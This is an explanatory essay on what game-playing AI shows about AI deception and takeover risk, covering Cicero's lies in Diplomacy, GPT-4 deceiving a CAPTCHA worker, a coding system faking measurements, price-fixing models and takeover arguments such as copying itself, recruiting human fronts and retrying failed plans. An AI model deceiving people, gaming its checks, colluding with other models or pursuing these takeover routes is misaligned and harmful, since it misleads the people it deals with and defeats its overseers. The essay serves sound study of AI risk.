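One risk is that officials will trust bad advice. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, expects people to keep the final say over nuclear weapons in most cases, but decision-support tools can influence how they see the problem and which options they consider. A fluent explanation makes this influence harder to notice. When GPT-5.2 launched its nuclear campaign in Payne's game, it described the attack as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". An official reading that summary might not realise how escalatory the proposal was. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts, but a more useful experiment would give experts a model's advice, some of it deliberately bad, and measure how often they followed it.

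Escalation could speed up even if the advice were usually good. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) argues that when one side uses AI to respond more quickly, its rivals feel pressure to do the same, which leaves everyone less time to think. Suppose each exchange between two automated systems has a 2% chance of producing a serious misunderstanding. If people can step in after five exchanges, the chance of at least one misunderstanding is about 10%. If they can't step in until after 50, it is about 64%. Payne's deadlines are only indirect evidence for this danger, because they limited the number of turns in a game rather than the time for each decision. The obvious precaution is to require a pause for human review before certain steps, but a government may refuse to pause if it believes its enemy won't.

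AI would give one side a planning advantage only if it were good at planning. The Mindgame tournament is more relevant to this question than the crisis studies, in which models played only each other. Even an AI that is poor at grand strategy could help a staff compare thousands of supply routes or strike schedules, where the combat model is relatively reliable and the aims are clear. No published trial seems to have measured how much this helps. A military could find out by giving the same planning problem to similar teams, half of them with AI, and having umpires play out the plans without knowing which teams used it.

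League and Dawson suggest that knowing which model a rival relies on could also be an advantage. In Go, attackers beat KataGo by practising against an exact copy of it. Similarly, if a government takes advice from a publicly available model, its rivals can run that model through simulated crises to learn when it recommends backing down. But they would also need to guess the model's instructions, and GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under deadlines shows how badly a forecast can fail when the circumstances differ. Keeping the model and its instructions secret would make such practice harder, but would also make the advice harder for outsiders to audit.

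## Game results as evidence in arguments about AI manipulation and takeover

People who warn about AI have long cited game results as evidence that AI can deceive people, that it is improving faster than experts expected, that a more capable AI would defeat humans in ways nobody can foresee, or that human ability is no limit on what machines can do. These arguments often end with a warning of takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. The same match can be good evidence for one of these claims and irrelevant to another.

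### How writers have used the results

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea of an AI takeover to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control. They include strategizing, "for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition", and social manipulation, which an AI could use to escape human control and win support. Both are much broader than skill at a board game, and the argument for them doesn't start from games. In the summary's example, an AI could use its ability in AI research to build its own social skills.

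Bostrom's first chapter draws a cautious lesson from games, which is that a win at chess was a poor guide to what machines would do next. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group*, board games seemed intellectually demanding but turned out to be easy for AI, whereas a seemingly easy task like identifying objects turned out to be hard.

Cicero seemed more relevant because it negotiated with people in ordinary English. When Meta announced it in November 2022, people who follow AI risk disagreed online about what it meant. Some had decided in advance to treat human-level play at Diplomacy as a warning sign, and one of them gave even odds that AI could do their job by 2030. Sceptics replied that five-minute turns and anonymous opponents favoured Cicero. Others worried less about Cicero's abilities than about Meta's willingness to train an AI to play a game known for betrayal.

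In their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside cited Cicero as an example of an AI that had learned to deceive. Hendrycks also co-wrote *AI Deception* (2023) with Park, Goldstein and colleagues. It makes the most detailed case against Cicero, and the journal *Patterns* published it in May 2024. Both works rely on Meta's one experiment, so they are not independent evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, returned to the example of chess in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

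### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said that early versions deceived people more openly and played badly, according to Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*. For that reason, the team added filters to make Cicero lie less. Brown also said that "deception exists on a spectrum" and that Cicero would still leave out information, such as a plan to attack the player it was writing to.

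Cicero based its messages on the orders it planned to give that turn, so what it told a player about the current turn would usually match its plan. This did not apply to promises about later turns, because the orders behind them came from a network that imitates people, not from the planner.

The language model also made mistakes. Experts judged that 7% of its unfiltered messages contradicted the plan, and the filter for such messages caught 65% of them in a separate test. If both tests were representative, about 2.5% of the messages it drafted would contradict the plan and get past that filter.

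Park and colleagues read the transcripts of Cicero's games and found several cases that Meta's paper had not reported:

- **A false alliance.** Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. Cicero won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.
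- **A broken agreement.** Playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- **An invented excuse.** After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

One defence of Cicero is that its plan changed. It replanned with every message, so each promise could have matched its plan at that moment. Park and colleagues reply that this can't explain the false alliance, because Cicero made its promise to England only after arranging the attack with Germany. That order of events makes the defence less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the plan could have switched to helping England and then back again. The transcript omits Cicero's plans, so it can't settle the matter. Meta released Cicero's code, so researchers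 could replay the position many times and record the plan behind each message. The defence fails if Cicero usually planned to help Germany while it was reassuring England.

Even if the defence succeeds, Cicero misled England. It did not warn England that its plan had changed, and a warning was unlikely because one of its filters dropped messages that would hurt its position. A system can therefore send only messages that are true when it writes them and still leave an ally with a false belief that helps the system win. Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition covers Cicero's case and doesn't require the AI to have beliefs or intentions.

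Another defence is that bluffing within the rules is not dishonest. Meta AI writes on its page about Diplomacy that players can "misrepresent their plans and double-deal". Players accept this, so breaking a promise in the game is not wrong in the way it would be in business. This answers the moral charge well, but England still held a false belief.

The excuse about the girlfriend is different because it was a claim about life outside the game, made to someone who had not been told that Cicero was a machine. But it is the weakest evidence of scheming, because Cicero's planner only planned orders to armies and fleets and could not have devised the excuse. The language model probably wrote what a person who had been away might write.

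*AI Deception* also counts bluffs by the poker program Pluribus as deception, though they fit the paper's definition less well. In Anna and Ben's betting game, Anna's best strategy makes one bet in four a bluff. If Ben knows this, he correctly believes there is a one-in-four chance that she is bluffing, so Anna has hidden her card without giving him a false belief. Cicero, by contrast, told England something specific and untrue, and England believed it. Cicero is therefore much better evidence than poker that an AI can deceive people.

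### How often Cicero broke its word

Transcripts chosen because they contain betrayals can't show how common betrayal was. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often it occurred in their own 24 games, using software to find messages in which a player committed to a move they then did not make.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
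| Cicero to another copy | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to other people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Per message, people broke their word to each other about twice as often as Cicero broke its word to them. But Cicero wrote far more messages, so the rates per player per game were almost the same, at about 1.3 broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for people. These numbers are rough because about half of the cases flagged by the detection software were wrong, and it missed about three in ten real ones. The software also checked only commitments to specific moves, so it would miss a player who agreed to a general alliance and then betrayed it.

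Players' suspicions are also a poor measure of lying. Players suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected each other, but they correctly identified only five of the 45 human-to-human lies that the senders had labelled.

Cicero broke its word about as often as human players did and was worse than they were at persuading people. These results don't support Park and colleagues' description of it as an "expert liar". Jonathan May, who worked on the study, said that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous", according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). But Meta's description of Cicero as "largely honest" was too generous, because someone told only that would not have expected the North Sea case.

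### What this implies for general AI systems

If Meta's account is right, training an AI to be more honest can also make it more successful, at least where it needs allies. That is encouraging, but an AI that needed someone's trust only once would have less reason to be honest.

If Park and colleagues are right, developers can try to make a system honest and still end up with one that deceives people to reach its goal. One clear case is enough to show that this is possible, but it doesn't show how often general systems would do it or that they would be good at it. Cicero also doesn't show that an AI would invent deception by itself, because its language model had learned from 40,000 games in which people lied to each other. DeepNash is better evidence of that, since it learned to bluff at Stratego without training on human games, although bluffing with a hidden piece is very different from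 making a false promise.

The explanation that Cicero changed its plans is only partly reassuring. Suppose an AI agent honestly tells a supplier that it will place an order, then finds a better price and says nothing. The supplier is left with materials it bought for the order. To make agents reliable, developers would have to train them both to describe their current plans accurately and to tell people when those plans change.

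If Cicero was only playing by the rules, its behaviour is weak evidence of how a model would act in ordinary work. The important question is then whether a model can tell when bluffing is acceptable. Models in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game deceived other players in ways the models would refuse to if asked directly, so they treat games differently to some extent. But a model could mistake a real negotiation for a game.

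Park and colleagues go further and argue that regulators should treat even specialised systems such as Cicero as high-risk, because the research behind them could help others build deceptive products. They suggest that an ethics board might have led Meta to choose a purely cooperative game. Bakhtin and colleagues had already acknowledged that similar technology could be used to defraud people, and called for more work on safeguards such as making bots identify themselves. The concern about later products is reasonable, but Cicero's planner works only for Diplomacy, and general language models have learned to deceive without it.

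These examples are much weaker evidence for claims about takeover. *AI Deception* compares AlphaStar's feints in StarCraft to the decoy tanks that Iraq used in the First Gulf War. The comparison illustrates why deception is useful in a conflict, but it isn't evidence that an AI would start one or that it could deceive the people who test and supervise it.

### Cicero as a sign of fast progress

Noam Brown began work on Diplomacy in 2019 and expected success to take a decade, according to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, but it took three years. An expert's surprise about their own project is evidence of fast progress, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the example was chosen.

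Suppose someone thinks that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. They give human-level Diplomacy by 2022 a 60% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. When the result arrives, they should raise their probability of fast progress to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

Now suppose they were following ten such milestones, each with the same odds and independent of the others, and mention only that at least one came early. The chance of at least one coming early is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, even if progress is slow, and it is nearly certain if progress is fast. The news should therefore raise their probability of fast progress only to about 53%. People who had named Diplomacy beforehand thus had more reason to take Cicero seriously than people who picked it out afterwards.

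What the missed forecast shows about the pace of AI progress depends on why it was wrong. Popular Science reports that progress in language models from 2019 onwards made the team think the full game was possible, which supports the view that AI in general was moving faster than expected. But Cicero was also a collection of specialised parts that a large team spent three years fitting together, and few other groups had tried, so the milestone may have come early because someone finally put in the effort. The blitz format also made the task easier than the one many forecasters had in mind.

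### Predicting the winner without the moves

An amateur who plays the chess program Stockfish can be almost certain of losing without knowing how. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to answer people who won't believe in an AI takeover until someone explains exactly how it would happen. As an argument for takeover, it needs several premises:

1. When one side is far more skilled at a contest, an observer can predict the winner without predicting the moves.
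2. A superhuman AI would be far more skilled than humans at gaining and keeping power.
3. It would try to take control, and humans would resist.
4. Its greater skill would outweigh the advantages humans start with, such as control of armies, factories and electricity.
5. Therefore the AI would win, although nobody can say how.

Chess supports the first premise well. Under the standard Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

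1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 800 points this is 99%, whatever opening the players choose. But the ratings come from the results of earlier chess games. Nobody has a record of earlier takeovers from which to calculate a rating, so the forecast would have to rest on skill at other things.

Even a good rating can mislead when the opponent is unusual. KataGo lost to an attacking program that was weaker at Go overall. But the attacker had to practise against a copy of KataGo first, so the loss is an exception to the rule that ratings predict who wins, rather than a refutation of it.

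The argument depends most on the premise that an AI's skill would outweigh humans' other advantages. Ordinary chess cannot support this premise because both sides start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had to play without its queen and both rooks, an amateur would be less certain to lose. The argument therefore needs separate evidence about how much a better strategist could achieve from a weak starting position. Chess also provides no evidence about whether an AI would seek control, since a game begins with both sides already competing.

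The chess example still answers the objection that predicting an AI takeover requires a detailed story of how it would happen. An amateur should expect to lose to Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play, and it would likewise be a mistake to dismiss takeover only because nobody can describe each step. But answering this objection does not show that a takeover will happen.

### Whether human ability is a ceiling

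Programs have beaten the best humans at chess, Go, poker and Stratego, so human performance was not the limit in those games. One of the strongest uses of these results is as evidence against the claim that machines can never surpass people at tasks requiring judgment or bluffing.

The results do not show that every task leaves room for improvement. Two careful adults can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superhuman AI could only draw with them. If Ben defends as well as possible in the betting game, no opponent can win more than a third of a chip per hand from him on average. Some real-world problems may have similar limits. Even the cleverest negotiator can't get more than the most the other side would pay before walking away.

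When an AI system passes the human level at one task, that is weak evidence of when it will do so at another. Even within the single game of Diplomacy, Cicero was probably better than people at planning moves but clearly worse at persuading other players. Researchers had to test persuasion itself to find out whether human persuaders are near the limit of what is possible. In experiments with short written conversations, AI moved opinions further than champion debaters did, which answers the question for that setting much more directly than any result from Stratego.

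### Whether general models have made the citations unnecessary

When Park and colleagues wrote, there was already evidence that general models can deceive people. In one test they describe, evaluators asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to hire someone to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The evaluators had given it some hints when it got stuck, but had not suggested lying. In another test, GPT-4 lied to an imaginary burglar 98% of the time by directing him to the room with the cheaper item, though many people would approve of that lie.

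Newer evidence comes from tasks closer to ordinary work. Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a simulated supplier about what it was paying for soda, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet talked quiz takers into wrong answers more often than paid human persuaders did. Writers no longer need to cite Cicero to show that current AI can deceive people. They don't need it to argue about the pace of progress either, because general models are now tested on many more tasks than one board game.

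Evidence from current models cannot replace the chess example. The example is about what one can predict without knowing the details, and a report that a chatbot lied to a supplier is not evidence about that.

Games also remain useful for studying deception because they make it easier to establish what a system planned. Cicero's plan was an explicit list of orders, so researchers can compare it with what Cicero told its allies. A language model may write out its reasoning, but Park and colleagues cite experiments in which such explanations left out what had determined the answer. If a model tells a supplier that it will order next month and then doesn't, its written reasoning may not show whether it ever planned to.

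## How much power better strategy would give

An AI system that plans better than any human may still face opponents who outnumber it, own far more and control the courts, the police and the power supply. The argument that superhuman chess play shows AI could take over depends on skill outweighing such advantages. Ordinary chess can't test that because both sides start with the same pieces.

### The case that long-range planning gains little

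In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including programming and hacking, and that someone may build a system with long-term goals. But they doubt that such a system would dominate people, for two reasons.

Foresight is less useful over longer periods. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one for the next few days, but for a date months away neither does much better than the seasonal average. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, while a company's ten-year strategy can be judged only after years. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be far better than people at tasks like bridge design and only slightly better, if at all, at leading companies or countries.

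The second is that the AI's opponents would have AI too. People could use systems with short-term goals to write code, find security holes or compare options. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. An adviser can justify selling a product at a loss by showing how much market share the firm would gain. The all-AI firm would have an advantage only if it had good plans that nobody could explain in terms like market share, such as a chess sacrifice that can be justified only by a vast tree of possible replies. Barak and Edelman see almost no evidence that such plans work outside games.

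*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* also cites Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who later ran large firms scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors about 1.2. It argues that if fast thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. This is the weakest part of its case. A reader on LessWrong points out that if leaders need several qualities, their average on any one will be lower, even if each is a big advantage. Differences among people are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

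### Why foresight runs out

Small errors in a forecast can grow until they swamp it. If an error starts at size e and doubles every T days, the forecast stays useful for

T × log₂(L/e)

days, where L is the largest error the planner can tolerate. With a doubling time of three days and a starting error a thousandth of L, that is about 30 days. Measuring everything a thousand times more precisely adds only another 30. To see a year ahead, the planner would need a starting error about 4 × 10³⁶ times smaller than L.

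Some things stay predictable for much longer. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy objects that wealth and technology have kept growing over long periods instead of settling into random variation, which leaves room for long-range planning. Barak replies that a simple rule captures the predictable part and the rest is noise. His reply works well for forecasting growth but less well for choosing what to build. For example, a government can see that a reservoir will be useful in 2040 without knowing what the weather will be that year.

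Other people's reactions are another difficulty. In *There is no hard takeoff* (2023), the programmer known as geohot considers training a huge model on stock-market data to get rich, but the model would have to account for the other computers trading in the market, whose owners have had the same idea. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* suggests that battles and elections are also too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict and control perfectly.

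Still, a strategist can gain by reacting sooner, even without seeing further ahead. Suppose customers prefer one of two products, and each week there is a 20% chance that their preference switches. Nobody can predict the switches. A firm that acts on week-old information offers the right product 80% of the time, and one that acts on four-week-old information does so only 56% of the time. An AI that reads the sales figures and changes the order the same day could therefore beat a slower, human-led firm with equally good forecasts. The human-led firm could give its own AI tools the same freedom, but it loses some of the benefit if a manager has to approve every change. Speed helps less where factories take years to build or laws need a vote.

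### Long chains and many small contests

How much a modest advantage is worth depends on how the contests fit together. Suppose an AI wins each contest against people 55% of the time, independently of the others. A plan that needs ten wins in a row succeeds with probability

0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.25%.

If contests are independent and an AI has a 55% chance of winning each one, it has about a 0.25% chance of winning ten in a row. An equally matched player has about a 0.1% chance, so the AI's advantage more than doubles the chance of success, but a plan that requires ten straight wins would still almost certainly fail. To have an even chance of ten straight wins, the AI would have to win each contest about 93% of the time. If it needs to win only a majority of 101 contests, a 55% chance in each gives it about an 84% chance of success.

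Trading, advertising and bidding for small contracts resemble the 101 contests, because each loss is small and there is always another try. Gains can also compound. A trader who stakes a tenth of their current capital on each of 1,000 even-money bets, with a 55% chance of winning each, would typically end up with about 150 times their starting capital. In a real market, the edge would probably shrink as the stakes grew, because other traders would notice and prices would move.

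A coup or a secret weapons programme is closer to the chain of ten, because one informer or one failed step can end it. A military campaign falls somewhere between, since a commander can lose battles and still win the war.

A good planner would try to avoid long chains or build in second chances. With two independent attempts at each of the ten steps, the chance of success rises from 0.25% to about 10%, and with three attempts to about 38%. A thousand independent tries at the original chain would have about a 92% chance of at least one success, if the other side neither punished failures nor learned from them. People who want to prevent a takeover therefore gain a lot from detecting failed attempts.

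The arithmetic also suggests that better strategy would help more with a gradual route to power, through thousands of profitable deals, than with a single daring plot. But the gradual route would take longer and be easier to see, and governments could change the rules along the way. One law barring AI systems from owning companies could affect all 101 contests at once, so their outcomes would no longer be independent.

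### Replies to Barak and Edelman, and what has changed

Another reader in the Alignment Forum discussion thinks extra intelligence helps most over intermediate time horizons. Two good forecasters both do well at short range and neither can do much at very long range, but in between the better one has an advantage. Barak and Edelman also expect AI to have a "sweet spot" of this kind. The disagreement is over whether a takeover could happen within that range.

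A more damaging reply is that an AI with no advantage at long plans would use short ones. It could break into computers, copy itself and recruit a few helpers, using technical skills that Barak and Edelman already agree it would have. They would answer that the defenders' AI has the same skills, so much of the dispute depends on whether people could trust their own AI.

One commenter describes how that trust could fail. Suppose a company rewards a coding system for good results in the first hour after release. The system may learn to fake the measurements. If the company discovers the fakery weeks later and trains against it, the system may become honest, or it may learn to fake results in ways that later checks also miss. In the second case, training on a short-term task has produced a system with a long-term aim. Another participant expects companies to notice such failures because they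 would hurt profits, and doubts that systems could hide them so well.

People also have the advantage of legal authority. A court can freeze a bank account, and a government can order a data centre to shut down. Better planning doesn't remove these powers, so an AI would need to hide, or find people willing to sign contracts and give orders for it. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader argues that people advised by AI would have an edge over an equally capable AI acting alone, because others would trust them more. Kosoy replies that an AI could use a human as a front, and that plenty of people would volunteer if the work brought them money and status.

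Events since 2022 have weakened two of the essay's premises. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, which they compared to persuading a dog to give up a bone. In experiments in 2026, AI changed people's opinions in written conversation more than champion debaters did, although most of the effect faded within months. Barak and Edelman also wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games. Since then, programs trained with reinforcement learning have flown a real F-16, and developers have used the method to train language models to reason and bargain.

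The premise that people have useful tools looks stronger. Attacks on the Go program KataGo showed that a weaker system can beat a stronger one, though defenders might not have an exact copy to practise against. Whether AI tools would be loyal is less certain. Models fixed prices with each other in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, but this is only weak evidence that AI systems would side with each other against the people they work for, because the stakes were imaginary and the models were seeking profit as instructed.

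The claim about AI chief executives remains open. In a recent trial, leading models started 15 real businesses and all of them lost money, as Barak and Edelman might have expected. But the best model in the simulated business also earned only about a quarter of what the simulation's designers thought possible, so current models fall short even where a better strategy could earn more. Their failures therefore don't show how much an unpredictable world would limit a better planner. Forecasting offers a cleaner test. If models were far better than the best human forecasters on questions several years ahead, foresight would be less limited than Barak and Edelman suppose.

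### Chess with missing pieces

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without some pieces, so the game tests how much material skill can make up for. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, describes playing odds games against the engine Stockfish. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about nine games in ten by avoiding blunders and trading off pieces until the extra queen decided the game. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, the results were about even. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win once.

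titotal concludes that enough resources can beat any amount of intelligence, so people who discovered a hostile AI early might defeat it. The essay adds that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the cleverer side outside chess, and that the experiment can't show how large an advantage people would need. A reader objects that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak.

Stockfish was not designed to play from so far behind. Several people have since adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, and trained networks specially for odds games. They worked independently of that engine's main project, and their results were very different from Stockfish's. The table counts each draw as half a point.

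| Leela starts without | Opponents | Time per player | Leela's score | Humans' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 17 players, from strong amateurs to international masters | 90 minutes | 22 | 9 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes | 44.5 | 14.5 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster | 3 minutes | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | A few minutes | 14 | 2 |
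| A queen, with the human missing a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | About 3 minutes | 14 | 20 |

The first two results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports Nakamura's matches, including a drawn match at an even faster speed in which Leela played without a queen. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that online records may overstate the engine's strength. The Jerusalem tournament is better evidence because the players met at a club, competed for prizes and had plenty of time. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Everyone who beat it there had an accuracy score of at least 97%.

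These results make it harder to say in advance how much extra material is enough to offset better play. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* valued a pawn at about 200 rating points and calculated that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500. By late 2025, a person needed to be close to international master level, a rating of around 2400, to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. An amateur like titotal would almost certainly lose at that speed.

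But there is still a limit. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Xiong was the only player to come out ahead when Leela gave up a queen for a knight, and he did so after losing on the first day. Time also matters a great deal. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was nearly 600 points lower in the long games than in blitz. If real conflicts are similar, the side with more resources should try to slow them down, for example by requiring a delay before any decision it can't reverse.

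The real world differs from chess in two ways that favour the AI. An AI that starts with few resources could earn money or take over computers, whereas a chess engine that starts without its queen doesn't get that queen back. People can also change sides, which chess pieces never do. A third difference favours people, because the developers of Leela's odds versions could improve them over more than a million games against the public, but nobody can practise taking over the world that many times.

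### Numbers instead of brilliance

An AI takeover might not need superior strategy. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that systems with roughly human skills would be a "civilization-level problem" if they wanted to disempower humanity and were about as numerous as people. His argument doesn't depend on how the dispute over foresight is resolved.

Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it, so a developer could run many copies. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations over 100 days. The same machines can perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If one copy needs 2 × 10¹³ operations a second to work at a human pace, the machines could run up to about 600,000 copies. That would be a very large workforce that didn't need sleep, but still less than a ten-thousandth of the world's population. To match humanity, the copies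 would need much more hardware, more efficient software or a much faster working pace.

*The bullseye framework* argues that one system is unlikely to be close to the best at everything a takeover requires, from engineering to running large organisations, since almost no human is. This objection is weaker for a large group of copies of the system, because each copy could specialise, as people in an army do. The copies could also try a plan many times, even if any single attempt would probably fail.

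Relying on many copies also creates weaknesses. The copies depend on chips and electricity that people control, at least at first. They share the same blind spots, so an attack that works on one may work on all. They would also need a common aim. In Payne's crisis games, copies of the same model led rival nuclear powers and competed with each other, though only because they had been assigned those roles. People could also run copies of their own AI systems for defence, though this would depend on those systems being reliable.

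### Small groups that conquered large states

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three historical conquests to challenge the idea that a conqueror must start with more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers in 1532 and later conquered it, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

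Cortés's conquest of Mexico depended heavily on native allies. According to Kokotajlo's account, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, so the Spanish were about 1% of their own side. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. Cortés's achievement was to lead a large coalition of people who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

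Cortés also didn't win by following a perfect long-range plan. The Aztecs drove his forces out of the capital in 1520, and he recovered by finding shelter and new allies in Tlaxcala, where people were already considering rebellion. This fits the view that adapting quickly can matter more than planning far ahead.

Critics object that the conquered states were already in disarray. Smallpox killed many people on all sides in Mexico, and a civil war had divided the Incas. Kokotajlo accepted that some disarray was necessary, but argued that it is common enough that the lesson still applies. He also warned that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. The three cases are famous successes, chosen without counting the expeditions that failed, so they can show that such conquests are possible but not how likely they are.

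The comparison with AI has further problems. The conquerors had ships, steel weapons and a home country that could send more men, while an AI would start out on other people's machines. The Aztecs knew almost nothing about the Spanish before the Spanish arrived, whereas people build AI systems and can test them. But a hostile AI wouldn't have to win over all of humanity. Like Cortés, it could offer to help one side in an existing conflict, and that side might accept because it feared its human rivals more than the AI.
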